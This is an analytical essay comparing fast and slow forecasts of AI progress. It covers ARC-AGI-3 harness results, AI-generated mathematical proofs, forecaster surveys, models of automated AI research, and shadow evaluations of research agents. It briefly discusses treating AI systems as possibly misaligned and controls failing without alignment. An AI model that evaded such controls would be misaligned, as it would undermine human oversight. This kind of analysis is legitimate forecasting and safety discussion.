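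The authors also expect that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that early 2029 will look basically like today. The *AI 2027* group agrees with this "only barely", since its members' medians begin in 2030. The word "probably" can cover very different forecasts. Suppose one author gives strong AGI a 45% chance of arriving before 2029 and another gives it 2% (both numbers are invented). Both can agree with the statement. If strong AGI does arrive before 2029, that will be strong evidence for the first author's view, which gave it 22.5 times as much probability as the second's. If it doesn't, the evidence will favor the second author's view by a factor of only 1.8 (98% against 55%).

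The workshop found no strongly held disagreement, even though the two sides' forecasts differed. As a result, a few uneventful years would do little to settle the dispute, a problem that also frustrated Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021. The authors wrote that they were still working together on measurements that would distinguish the two futures sooner.

Finally, both sides predict that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as the Industrial Revolution did with most physical ones. They expect that people would still supervise AI and decide how to use it. *AI 2027* predicts that something more important than any earlier technology will follow very soon after the internet-sized change.

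On policy, the two sides agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current systems control critical infrastructure, weapons or government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, the law to protect whistleblowers, and governments to employ people who understand the technology. They think AI's spread through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its risks by using it. They also agree that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. They differ on what to do about strong AGI, because only the *AI 2027* group expects controls to fail unless someone has first solved alignment.

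### How much follows from the definition

Both sides accept that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Much of this concession follows from the definition of strong AGI. Their argument that people will move to new work fails because strong AGI could do that work too. The definition also includes autonomy, so AI's ability to work without supervision is already assumed. Assuming deployment also removes much of the dispute about institutions, because firms and governments would already have allowed its use.

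Two doctors may agree that a drug would end cancer deaths if it cured every cancer and reached every patient, but still disagree about every drug now in development.

Some of the agreement is substantive, though. Narayanan and Kapoor named an event that would count against them and set a deadline for it, which people who predict slow change can easily avoid doing. They could have argued instead that even strong AGI would have to wait for clinical trials, building permits and new factories. The definition doesn't rule this out or specify how fast medicine or manufacturing would change, so one person could sign the statement expecting new cures within months and another expecting them to take decades.

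The two sides disagree about whether anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen see today's systems as forerunners of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI of any kind as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they don't think a company could build strong AGI without a feedback loop with the real world, for example by just making language models larger. They accept that gradual progress might lead to strong AGI, with their framework still useful along the way, but they think that endpoint is too far off to plan for.

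This difference would make it hard to agree that strong AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That is a property of the system alone, which a laboratory could in principle test. If AGI also depends on the environment, the same system might qualify at a software company that gives it full access to code and records, but not at a hospital that limits its access.

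The joint essay's condition includes deployment, which makes the two sides' forecasts look alike. A condition without deployment would reveal more of the dispute. Suppose that by 2030 one company's AI did all of that company's AI research unaided, but hardly anyone outside the company used it. The *AI 2027* group would expect an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a lack of real-world data, among other things, to hold the system back.

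A commenter on the essay suggested another useful test by asking whether Narayanan and Kapoor were ruling out a technique that would let AI learn to handle complicated travel bookings from ten examples rather than ten thousand. With such a technique, AI might still need the feedback loop but get through it much faster.

### ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026

The benchmark prediction was the first that anyone could check. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all the games.

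In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness affects how much the model can carry over from one step to the next. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model keep only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The table gives scores at three levels of reasoning effort.

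| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected the score more than the effort did. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the lower score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison, which the site itself had printed earlier. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already attributed a threefold gain to retained reasoning and condensed histories.

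AI had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3 before 2027 with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness, and the joint essay does not specify a harness. The essay also sets a higher bar than ARC Prize does, because its prediction was about AI outscoring the best humans. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and compared Astra with the median player among those who completed each level. Astra needed fewer actions than that player on 96% of levels when run with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort. The prediction also covered many other benchmarks, though ARC-AGI-3 was among those where saturation would have seemed least likely in 2025.

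The efficiency result matters more to the disagreement than the score does. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could solve. The number of actions measures how much experience a player needs to learn a game, and one reason to expect a slow feedback loop is that AI learns less than people do from each experience. The result is therefore modest evidence for the fast side. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the result without changing their view, because they said in advance that it might happen and wouldn't show that AI could do the corresponding work.

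### Mathematics and "new science"

The essay's boldest prediction about early 2029 is that "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science". It appears in a passage about what the world will probably look like, so the authors may be less certain than the wording suggests. If AI independently discovers new science before 2029, the prediction would probably be wrong, since AI is unlikely to lose an ability it already has, but nobody can confirm the prediction until then.

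In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane, from a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. A much more famous problem followed in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can if a smooth external force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

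People played a large part in directing this work. OpenAI's researchers began after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with the others. The agents found the proof, but the researchers kept judging which work looked promising, which is much of what fast and slow forecasters mean by research taste.

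The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used language models to solve another version of the problem without viscosity. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to external forces after learning of their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

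Mathematicians believed the AI's 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 groups of related results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company told Scientific American nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. This would be much closer to independent discovery than the September proof. However, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The manuscripts are also a selection, since OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant.

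Verification of the October results is uneven. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results then had a version in Lean. The lack of a Lean version doesn't suggest that a proof is wrong, because deep results that a paper can cite may have to be proved from scratch in Lean, as Epoch AI noted. OpenAI acknowledged that the unchecked proofs might contain errors. Its advisory group of mathematicians had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

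The most thoroughly checked result came in November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, specialists certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the logic. Alpöge had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a problem he already understood. Anthropic's model Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he has not yet mastered, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. He and Buckmaster also posted a proof that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no external force, but as of late November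 nobody outside their team had reported checking it.

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not how much a person contributed to it. There is therefore very good evidence that AI can prove important new theorems, but the evidence that it can do so from one prompt is mostly OpenAI's own account.

Whether the prediction has already failed depends on what "independently" means. If it means proving a result after a person poses the question, AI has probably done this in mathematics, more than two years before the date in the essay. If it also includes choosing the question and recognising which answers matter, none of these results qualifies, because people chose the problems. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, since a computer can check a proof and no experiments are needed. The results therefore give much less reason to expect independent discoveries in biology or medicine.

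Both sides made the prediction about science, so its failure would embarrass both, though probably Narayanan and Kapoor more, since the *AI 2027* group had only barely accepted the passage containing it. But Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that passage because they did not expect strong AGI soon, and the mathematical results don't require strong AGI. They could give up the prediction and keep their forecast for strong AGI, provided they accept that AI can make discoveries long before it can do everything else people do.

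## Whether autonomous AI research would speed up AI progress

The fast case depends on the claims that AI will soon be able to do AI research mostly unsupervised, and that AI progress will become much faster as a result. The ability to prove theorems that people have posed is not enough. A forecaster can accept one of these claims and reject the other. AI might take over the research but still have to wait for computing power, or it might lack the necessary judgement for decades and then speed up the research enormously.

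### The METR pilot survey

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute released a pilot survey that asked about the two claims separately. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various levels of research ability by 2027. The experts all had some experience of forecasting AI, and five had done machine-learning research or had an advanced degree in a related subject. METR doesn't regard them as representative of AI experts.

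The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines more computing power with better algorithms. Growth in effective compute between an older model and a more capable newer one is how many times more computing power the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer one. The developers are assumed to use the algorithms of their own day and to have about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. For example, if the newer model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

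It is hard to decide when two very different models have "the same performance". Earlier researchers often compared how well models predict text, but this misses what a model gains from later training, such as learning to reason at length. The survey was therefore based on a hypothetical panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other tests to judge each model's economic value. Since no such panel exists, the forecasters had to guess how it would judge the models as well as how AI would develop.

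The forecasters had to say whether effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Growth compounds, so tripling its pace means cubing the yearly growth factor. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold each year (an invented figure), it would have grown a millionfold over the six years, and it would have to grow a thousandfold each year to match that in two.

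This would be unprecedented, but *AI 2027* describes something faster. In its scenario, overall progress becomes three times as fast once algorithmic research is five times as fast. OpenBrain passes that point between March and June 2027.

The median expert gave a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would triple, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements in the later stages of training were the most likely to accelerate.

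The forecasters then assumed that AI did better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended research projects. The experts' median became 20.5% and the superforecasters' became 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing such AI would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

That conclusion is tentative because almost all the movement came from the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts may have barely changed because they already expected such AI by 2027, or because they thought it would make little difference. The median of eight forecasts can also stay the same while individual forecasts rise and fall. The typical forecasts in the two groups also converged on a low probability, about a one in five chance that the pace of AI progress would triple, even with AI that beats people at month-long projects.

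The groups disagreed again under a stronger assumption. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought the pace of AI progress would more likely than not triple, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts therefore saw a big difference between AI that wins at month-long projects and AI that can take over the whole job. Autonomy was a crux for many of the forecasters, but the degree of autonomy mattered a great deal.

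Forecasters can also give similar numbers for different reasons. In a larger survey in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that experts and superforecasters mostly expected similar amounts of progress, but their written explanations differed deeply. For instance, some forecasters saw data centre construction as a bubble, while others saw it as a sign that AI agents would soon earn companies much more money.

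The pilot also covered RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that take a person about a day each. The forecasters assumed that AI scored 1.4, which one participant described as roughly the average of the best human scores. Neither group thought they would learn much about acceleration from this score. Many participants expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027 anyway, and one thought developers would end up training for it, even unintentionally. Another pointed out that the benchmark hardly tests novelty or open-ended planning.

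The two groups remained far apart on the consequences for society. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within one year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. When asked to assume that AI progress became three or even ten times faster, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained large. If everyone's estimate tripled, for example, 18% would become 54% but 0.5% would become only 1.5%. The superforecasters doubted that even AGI would have such effects, because of physical barriers and human intervention.

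All these medians are fragile. On several questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR found signs in their written reasons that some had interpreted the concepts differently. The pilot is best used as a source of hypotheses about where forecasters disagree. Its most useful hypothesis is that forecasters learn far more from month-long open-ended projects than from day-long tasks.

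### Four models of automated research

The CSET workshop of July 2025 was a closed-door meeting, lasting a day and a half, mainly about the automation of AI research. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) reported the findings. Larsen co-wrote the report. Kapoor attended the workshop but did not help write the report, although two of its diagrams adapt ones he had posted online.

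The participants had good evidence that AI was already useful in AI research. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company had used its internal tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. But people with strong views about where this would lead fell into two groups that kept talking past each other because they pictured how automation would happen differently. The report describes four such pictures.

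In the first two scenarios, which the report calls explosion and fizzle, AI takes over a growing share of the research. In an explosion, AI makes research perhaps 20% more productive at first, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive, and soon overcomes any bottleneck. In a fizzle, AI takes over the work just as steadily, but the research yields too little to sustain the improvement, and AI's abilities level off early.

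In a simplified example, accelerating and slowing AI progress can look similar at the start. Suppose that whenever AI becomes twice as good at research, research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling requires more work because people and AIs have already used the easy ideas. If each doubling requires one and a half times as much work as the last, it takes three quarters as long, so the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on. Any number of them would fit into four years, though in reality some physical limit would end the series. If each doubling requires three times as much work as the last, they take 12 months, 18 months, 27 months and longer. AI has automated the research equally well in both cases, and the outcomes differ because ideas get harder to find more quickly in the second.

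The third picture relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest continues at its old speed, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 80 days' worth of a 100-day research project ten times faster, that part takes 8 days and the other 20 days of work remain. The project then takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. If AI does 95 days' worth at the same rate, the project takes 14.5 days, a speed-up of about 6.9 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speed-up would be only 5 times in the first case and 20 times in the second.

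Under this rule, tripling the overall pace of AI progress requires research to go five times as fast. AI that works ten times faster than people would have to do about 89% of the research to reach that speed.

In the fourth picture, the expanding pie, researchers keep finding that further progress needs something new that AI can't yet do. If the faster work in the 95-day example creates ten extra days of tasks for people, the project takes 24.5 days and the speed-up falls from 6.9 to 4.1. Progress could still be rapid, but people would remain central to it.

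### Where each side rejects the other's model

Fast forecasters accept Amdahl's law but reject the assumption that the human share of the work stays the same. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the superhuman coder is not required to come up with ideas or set priorities, so even 50,000 of them speed up OpenBrain's research only fourfold. But AI that can do every part of the research arrives five months after the superhuman coder in the story.

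If AI is very fast, the speed-up depends heavily on whether the last few per cent of research is automated. With AI that works a hundred times faster than people, automating 80% of the research speeds it up about 4.8 times, automating 95% about 16.8 times, and automating all of it 100 times. Two forecasters may therefore agree about nearly every task and still forecast very different futures, if one expects the human share to reach zero soon and the other expects it to stay at 5% for decades.

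*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier models, one by the researcher Tom Davidson and one by Epoch AI called GATE, that divide AI research and development into many tasks and forecast how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Both models count computing power for experiments as a separate input, so they allow for some bottlenecks. If the extra compute needed is small, AI reaches full automation quickly and people hold back the research only briefly.

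Slow forecasters doubt that the remaining tasks are just harder versions of the ones AI has already taken over. According to Toner and colleagues, someone with this view might argue that AI is automating the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and grade, so rapid progress on them only brings researchers to the next bottleneck sooner. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that some bottlenecks go unnoticed until they start to cause problems. Nobody realised, for example, how important good training environments would be until developers found them useful for getting models to reason at length, or how important power supplies would be until companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

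Current models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. A slow forecaster could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while a fast forecaster could reply that the problem is only in the software around the models, and that better tools will let the models catch up quickly. Toner and colleagues feared that each group could explain away contrary evidence in this way for years.

The examples about training environments and power supplies show that new bottlenecks appear, but people found ways around both, and AI kept improving. These examples fit the expanding pie better than Amdahl's law with a fixed human share. The argument for slow progress requires the new tasks to resist automation for a long time, and past examples can't show that they would resist AI much better at research than today's.

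Even if AI research were completely automated, it would still be uncertain whether the resulting systems were good at anything else. Workshop participants disagreed about this, partly because they had different views on how much data AI needs to learn a new task and how often it must wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next.

### Testing agents on unpublished research

Toner and colleagues arranged the tasks of AI research on a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and warned that little evidence about them might appear until shortly before AI could do everything.

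In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried to test the upper rungs with a method they called shadow evaluation, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the main question of a research paper that was finished but not yet public, then had the researchers who wrote the paper grade its work. The agent couldn't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

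Two groups of researchers supplied questions from papers they had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first group, from the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether one can describe and control a language model's personality by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second, which included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, asked how to detect that a model for tables of data is becoming less accurate on new cases before anyone knows the right answers. Both groups wrote their questions without hinting at promising approaches.

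For each question, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running itself, and separate computing credit for experiments. It ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work for long periods). It could delegate work to copies of itself and send drafts to AI reviewers. The team fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft, but never gave advice about the research.

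Both groups rejected the results. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personalities got 2 and the one on tables got 1. The graders found the writing almost impossible to follow and the experiments badly chosen. Nguyen's main objection was that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

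The agents' first hypotheses resembled those that the human researchers had started with, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, never tried a fundamentally different one. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget. Engineering had little to do with the failures. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments without help.

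The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again, which suggests poor research taste.

Before the experiments, twelve of the project's collaborators estimated the probability that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. Their median was 30%, with individual answers ranging from 10% or less to 95%. Seven expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity or judgement. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering thought an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but the agents resolved every obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw itself.

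### How much the rejections show

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not independent. They knew an AI had written the papers, they had their own preferred answers to the questions, and several were co-authors of the study. Stephan Rabanser belonged to the core team and to the group whose paper on tables the agent was shadowing. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the design and interpretation. They published the graders' reviews in full so that others could check them.

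One reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that the test measured the scaffold (the software around the model) as well as the model. Keeping track of time and money, or deciding when the work is good enough, may depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. Kirgis and colleagues had partly tested this by repeating the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, Codex. This agent failed in much the same ways, although it found and used a real dataset, while the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes to the data.

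The second run instead spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and had almost nothing left for writing. The team argues that more time would only have produced longer papers with the same faults. That is convincing for the agents that left most of their money unspent, but less so for the one that ran out. Spending most of a budget on early ideas shows poor judgement, but an agent that did so might still have written a better paper with more money.

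The team also could not test the strongest model available, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to test more papers with newer models.

Despite these reservations, shadow evaluations come closer than any other test described here to testing the METR pilot's condition that AI would beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects by 2027. In the summer of 2026, AI was well short of meeting it. The agents needed to match strong human researchers, but two groups of specialists rejected the agents' work without hesitation. Anyone who treated that condition as informative, as the pilot's superforecasters did, would have no reason yet to raise their forecast.

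The study suggests one way AI could still improve quickly. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers, much as *AI 2027* imagines models learning research taste. The reviewers in this study correctly rejected both papers, but because both were bad, the result doesn't show whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. Giving the same reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers would help to settle this. In one early sign of trouble, the AI reviewers listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious.

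AI progress could also accelerate without this kind of autonomy. Kirgis and colleagues concede that open-ended research may not be necessary for acceleration. AI has made rapid progress on problems where a computer can measure success, such as making a program run faster or a training method cost less. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this could speed up work on efficiency but doubt that it would lead to explosive progress in general.

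The METR pilot's measure, however, includes efficiency. Halving the computing power that a model needs for a given performance doubles effective compute, even if an AI with narrow skills found the improvement. In principle, AI could therefore help triple the pace of progress by the pilot's measure without ever choosing a good research question. If that happened, Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say this was not the kind of acceleration they had doubted. A future survey should have separate questions about efficiency and new abilities.

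### Whether this was the joint work the two sides had promised

Based on the published record, the shadow evaluations appear to have originated separately from the shared measurements that the two sides were working on when they wrote their joint essay, although the two efforts look similar.

AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* introduced CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) as a series of tests in realistic conditions, run by people from government, universities and non-profit organisations with a range of expectations about AI. In the first experiment, an agent successfully built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set out the method in May in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*.

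Toner and Steve Newman, who both helped organise the CSET workshop, co-authored that paper and the shadow evaluations. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Carlini co-authored neither. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they had wanted to test open-ended research for two years, since releasing a benchmark on reproducing published studies, and that colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute suggested the method. By their account, their interest began around the summer of 2024, well before either *AI 2027* or the workshop.

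The workshop may still have influenced the project through its attendees. But the project was not an adversarial collaboration in Kahneman's sense, because no member of the *AI 2027* group helped decide what would count as success. AI as Normal Technology says that its authors would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future. An adversarial collaborator would probably have insisted on agreeing in advance which model to use, how much money to give it, and how good a paper would have to be to change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds.

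### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies have much better access to evidence about automated research than outsiders do, and their accounts are more favourable. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude contributed.

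The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had achieved an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term to mean a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

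These claims are compatible with the shadow evaluations, because a system can be very good at well-defined tasks and still be unable to decide, over six days, that it is working on the wrong idea. The figures are also weaker evidence of a speed-up than they appear. If Claude did 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, because checking its work takes time.

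Outsiders cannot verify most such claims. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the new model's capabilities and safety doesn't mention this.

Honest estimates can also be wrong. When introducing a survey of how much people gain from AI tools, METR (2026) warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. METR asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced, because a researcher who finishes twice as many experiments may not learn twice as much.

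A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. On 30 November 2026, METR described a pilot in which it randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Comparing the two groups can show how much a newer model helps with a fixed, measurable task, but not whether AI would have picked a task worth doing, which is where the agents in the shadow evaluations failed.

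## Whether experiments and real-world learning set the pace

Even an AI that could do research unsupervised would have to test its ideas. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discussed how much this testing slows AI progress. Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that progress would be faster.

### The speed limit

Narayanan's argument starts from unusual cases. An AI that books travel may handle ordinary trips well but fail when an airline changes a fare halfway through a purchase. Developers can write special code for each case, or the AI can learn to handle them. Narayanan expects AI to learn them eventually, but he thinks much of that learning has to happen on real tasks inside real organisations.

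This takes time because developers have to wait for the data, and because people don't like being test subjects for a system that still makes mistakes. Narayanan emphasizes the consequences of errors. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, more useful than shopping agents because a report doesn't take costly actions in the world. The two delays also reinforce each other, since people use a system less when they don't trust it, so developers collect data on fewer of the cases it needs to learn from.

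Suppose an AI has to see a certain problem 100 times to learn it, the problem comes up once in 10,000 bookings, and the company handles 1,000 bookings a day. The AI would need about 1,000 days to learn it, or about ten days if it could learn from a single example.

Cotra replied that AI might get most of its practice elsewhere. Code, games and simulations supply almost unlimited data, and mistakes in them do no harm. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training. Cotra suggested that ten million rounds of practice on video games might reduce the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000, an effect researchers call transfer.

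She also described the gap between capability and reliability differently. In her view, AI was already superhuman at some tasks but worse than people at noticing its own mistakes and learning from little data. If it matched people at both, developers might not have to remove errors one at a time. Narayanan accepted that the gap could close quickly but thought it would probably take a long time.

Narayanan tested each new model by playing rock-paper-scissors and letting it go first, so he won every time. When he asked why, the model would suggest that he was good at reading robot minds. Its answer missed that players normally move at the same time, while people in a chat take turns. By early 2025 a newer model, o3-mini, correctly answered that he was choosing moves to beat it, but its explanation of the turns was still confused. Narayanan suspected that better reasoning could not make up for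 a poor understanding of context, but said experimental evidence would shift his view.

Cotra worried that AI companies might not bother to build a good personal assistant, because it would be much easier to build after AI had accelerated AI research. If so, the lack of such products would not be very reassuring. Narayanan thought companies were unlikely to do this, because he believed much of the learning has to come from deployment.

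### What would have changed their minds

Narayanan said the speed limit was too broad a claim to test with a yes-or-no forecasting question, and that people should instead compare many indicators with what each worldview predicts. He was still quite specific about what would change his view.

| Observation | Narayanan's reaction in April 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations | Would count against the speed limit | Strong results on unfamiliar games, but poor results on open-ended research |
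| A real-world skill, such as planning weddings, developed mostly in a laboratory | The most convincing kind of experiment | No clear public example |
| An agent that is slow and expensive but reliable at a task like shopping | "Super convincing" | No clear public example |
| A general assistant by 2026 that he would want to use for email and flights | A big shift | Companies sell agents, but their reliability remains unproven |
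| AI companies deferring to AI across most of their work | Would substantially change his views | Growing use in research, under human supervision |

GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence of transfer so far. But as Cotra pointed out in 2025, measuring transfer requires knowing what an AI trained on, and outsiders don't know how closely Astra's training resembled these games. Using skills from other games to learn a new one is also a much smaller step than learning to run a research project.

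Narayanan took the slow, expensive agent seriously because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. In 2025 he had seen no sign that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. In the shadow evaluations, two of the three agents left much of their budget unspent. This doesn't rule out a reliable shopping agent, since research is harder than shopping, but it shows that a generous budget doesn't help an agent that stops too early.

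The last observation in the table has come closest to happening. Cotra had imagined looking inside the AI companies and finding AI working at the level of a team leader, making procurement decisions and moving large sums of money. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads describes something like this in one department, but it doesn't cover sales or purchasing. If similar figures appeared for the rest of a company and outsiders could check them, Narayanan would, by his own account, have to change his mind about a lot.

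Cotra did not name an equally specific result that would have moved her towards Narayanan's view. She said that measurement and transparency could show whether the world she feared was coming about, so evidence that companies needed vast amounts of data for each job would presumably have reassured her.

### The 2023 dialogue

Cotra had already argued about transfer in 2023, in a three-hour written dialogue with Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research organisation Epoch AI. The moderator, Oliver Habryka, asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

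Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected AI to get much better within a few years at transferring skills to new tasks. Cotra said that people can run companies with brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah, and that language models had nothing like that ability to generalise. Erdil considered weak transfer one of the main reasons why AI would not speed up the economy or AI research very much. He said he would move substantially towards Cotra's view if an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour of play.

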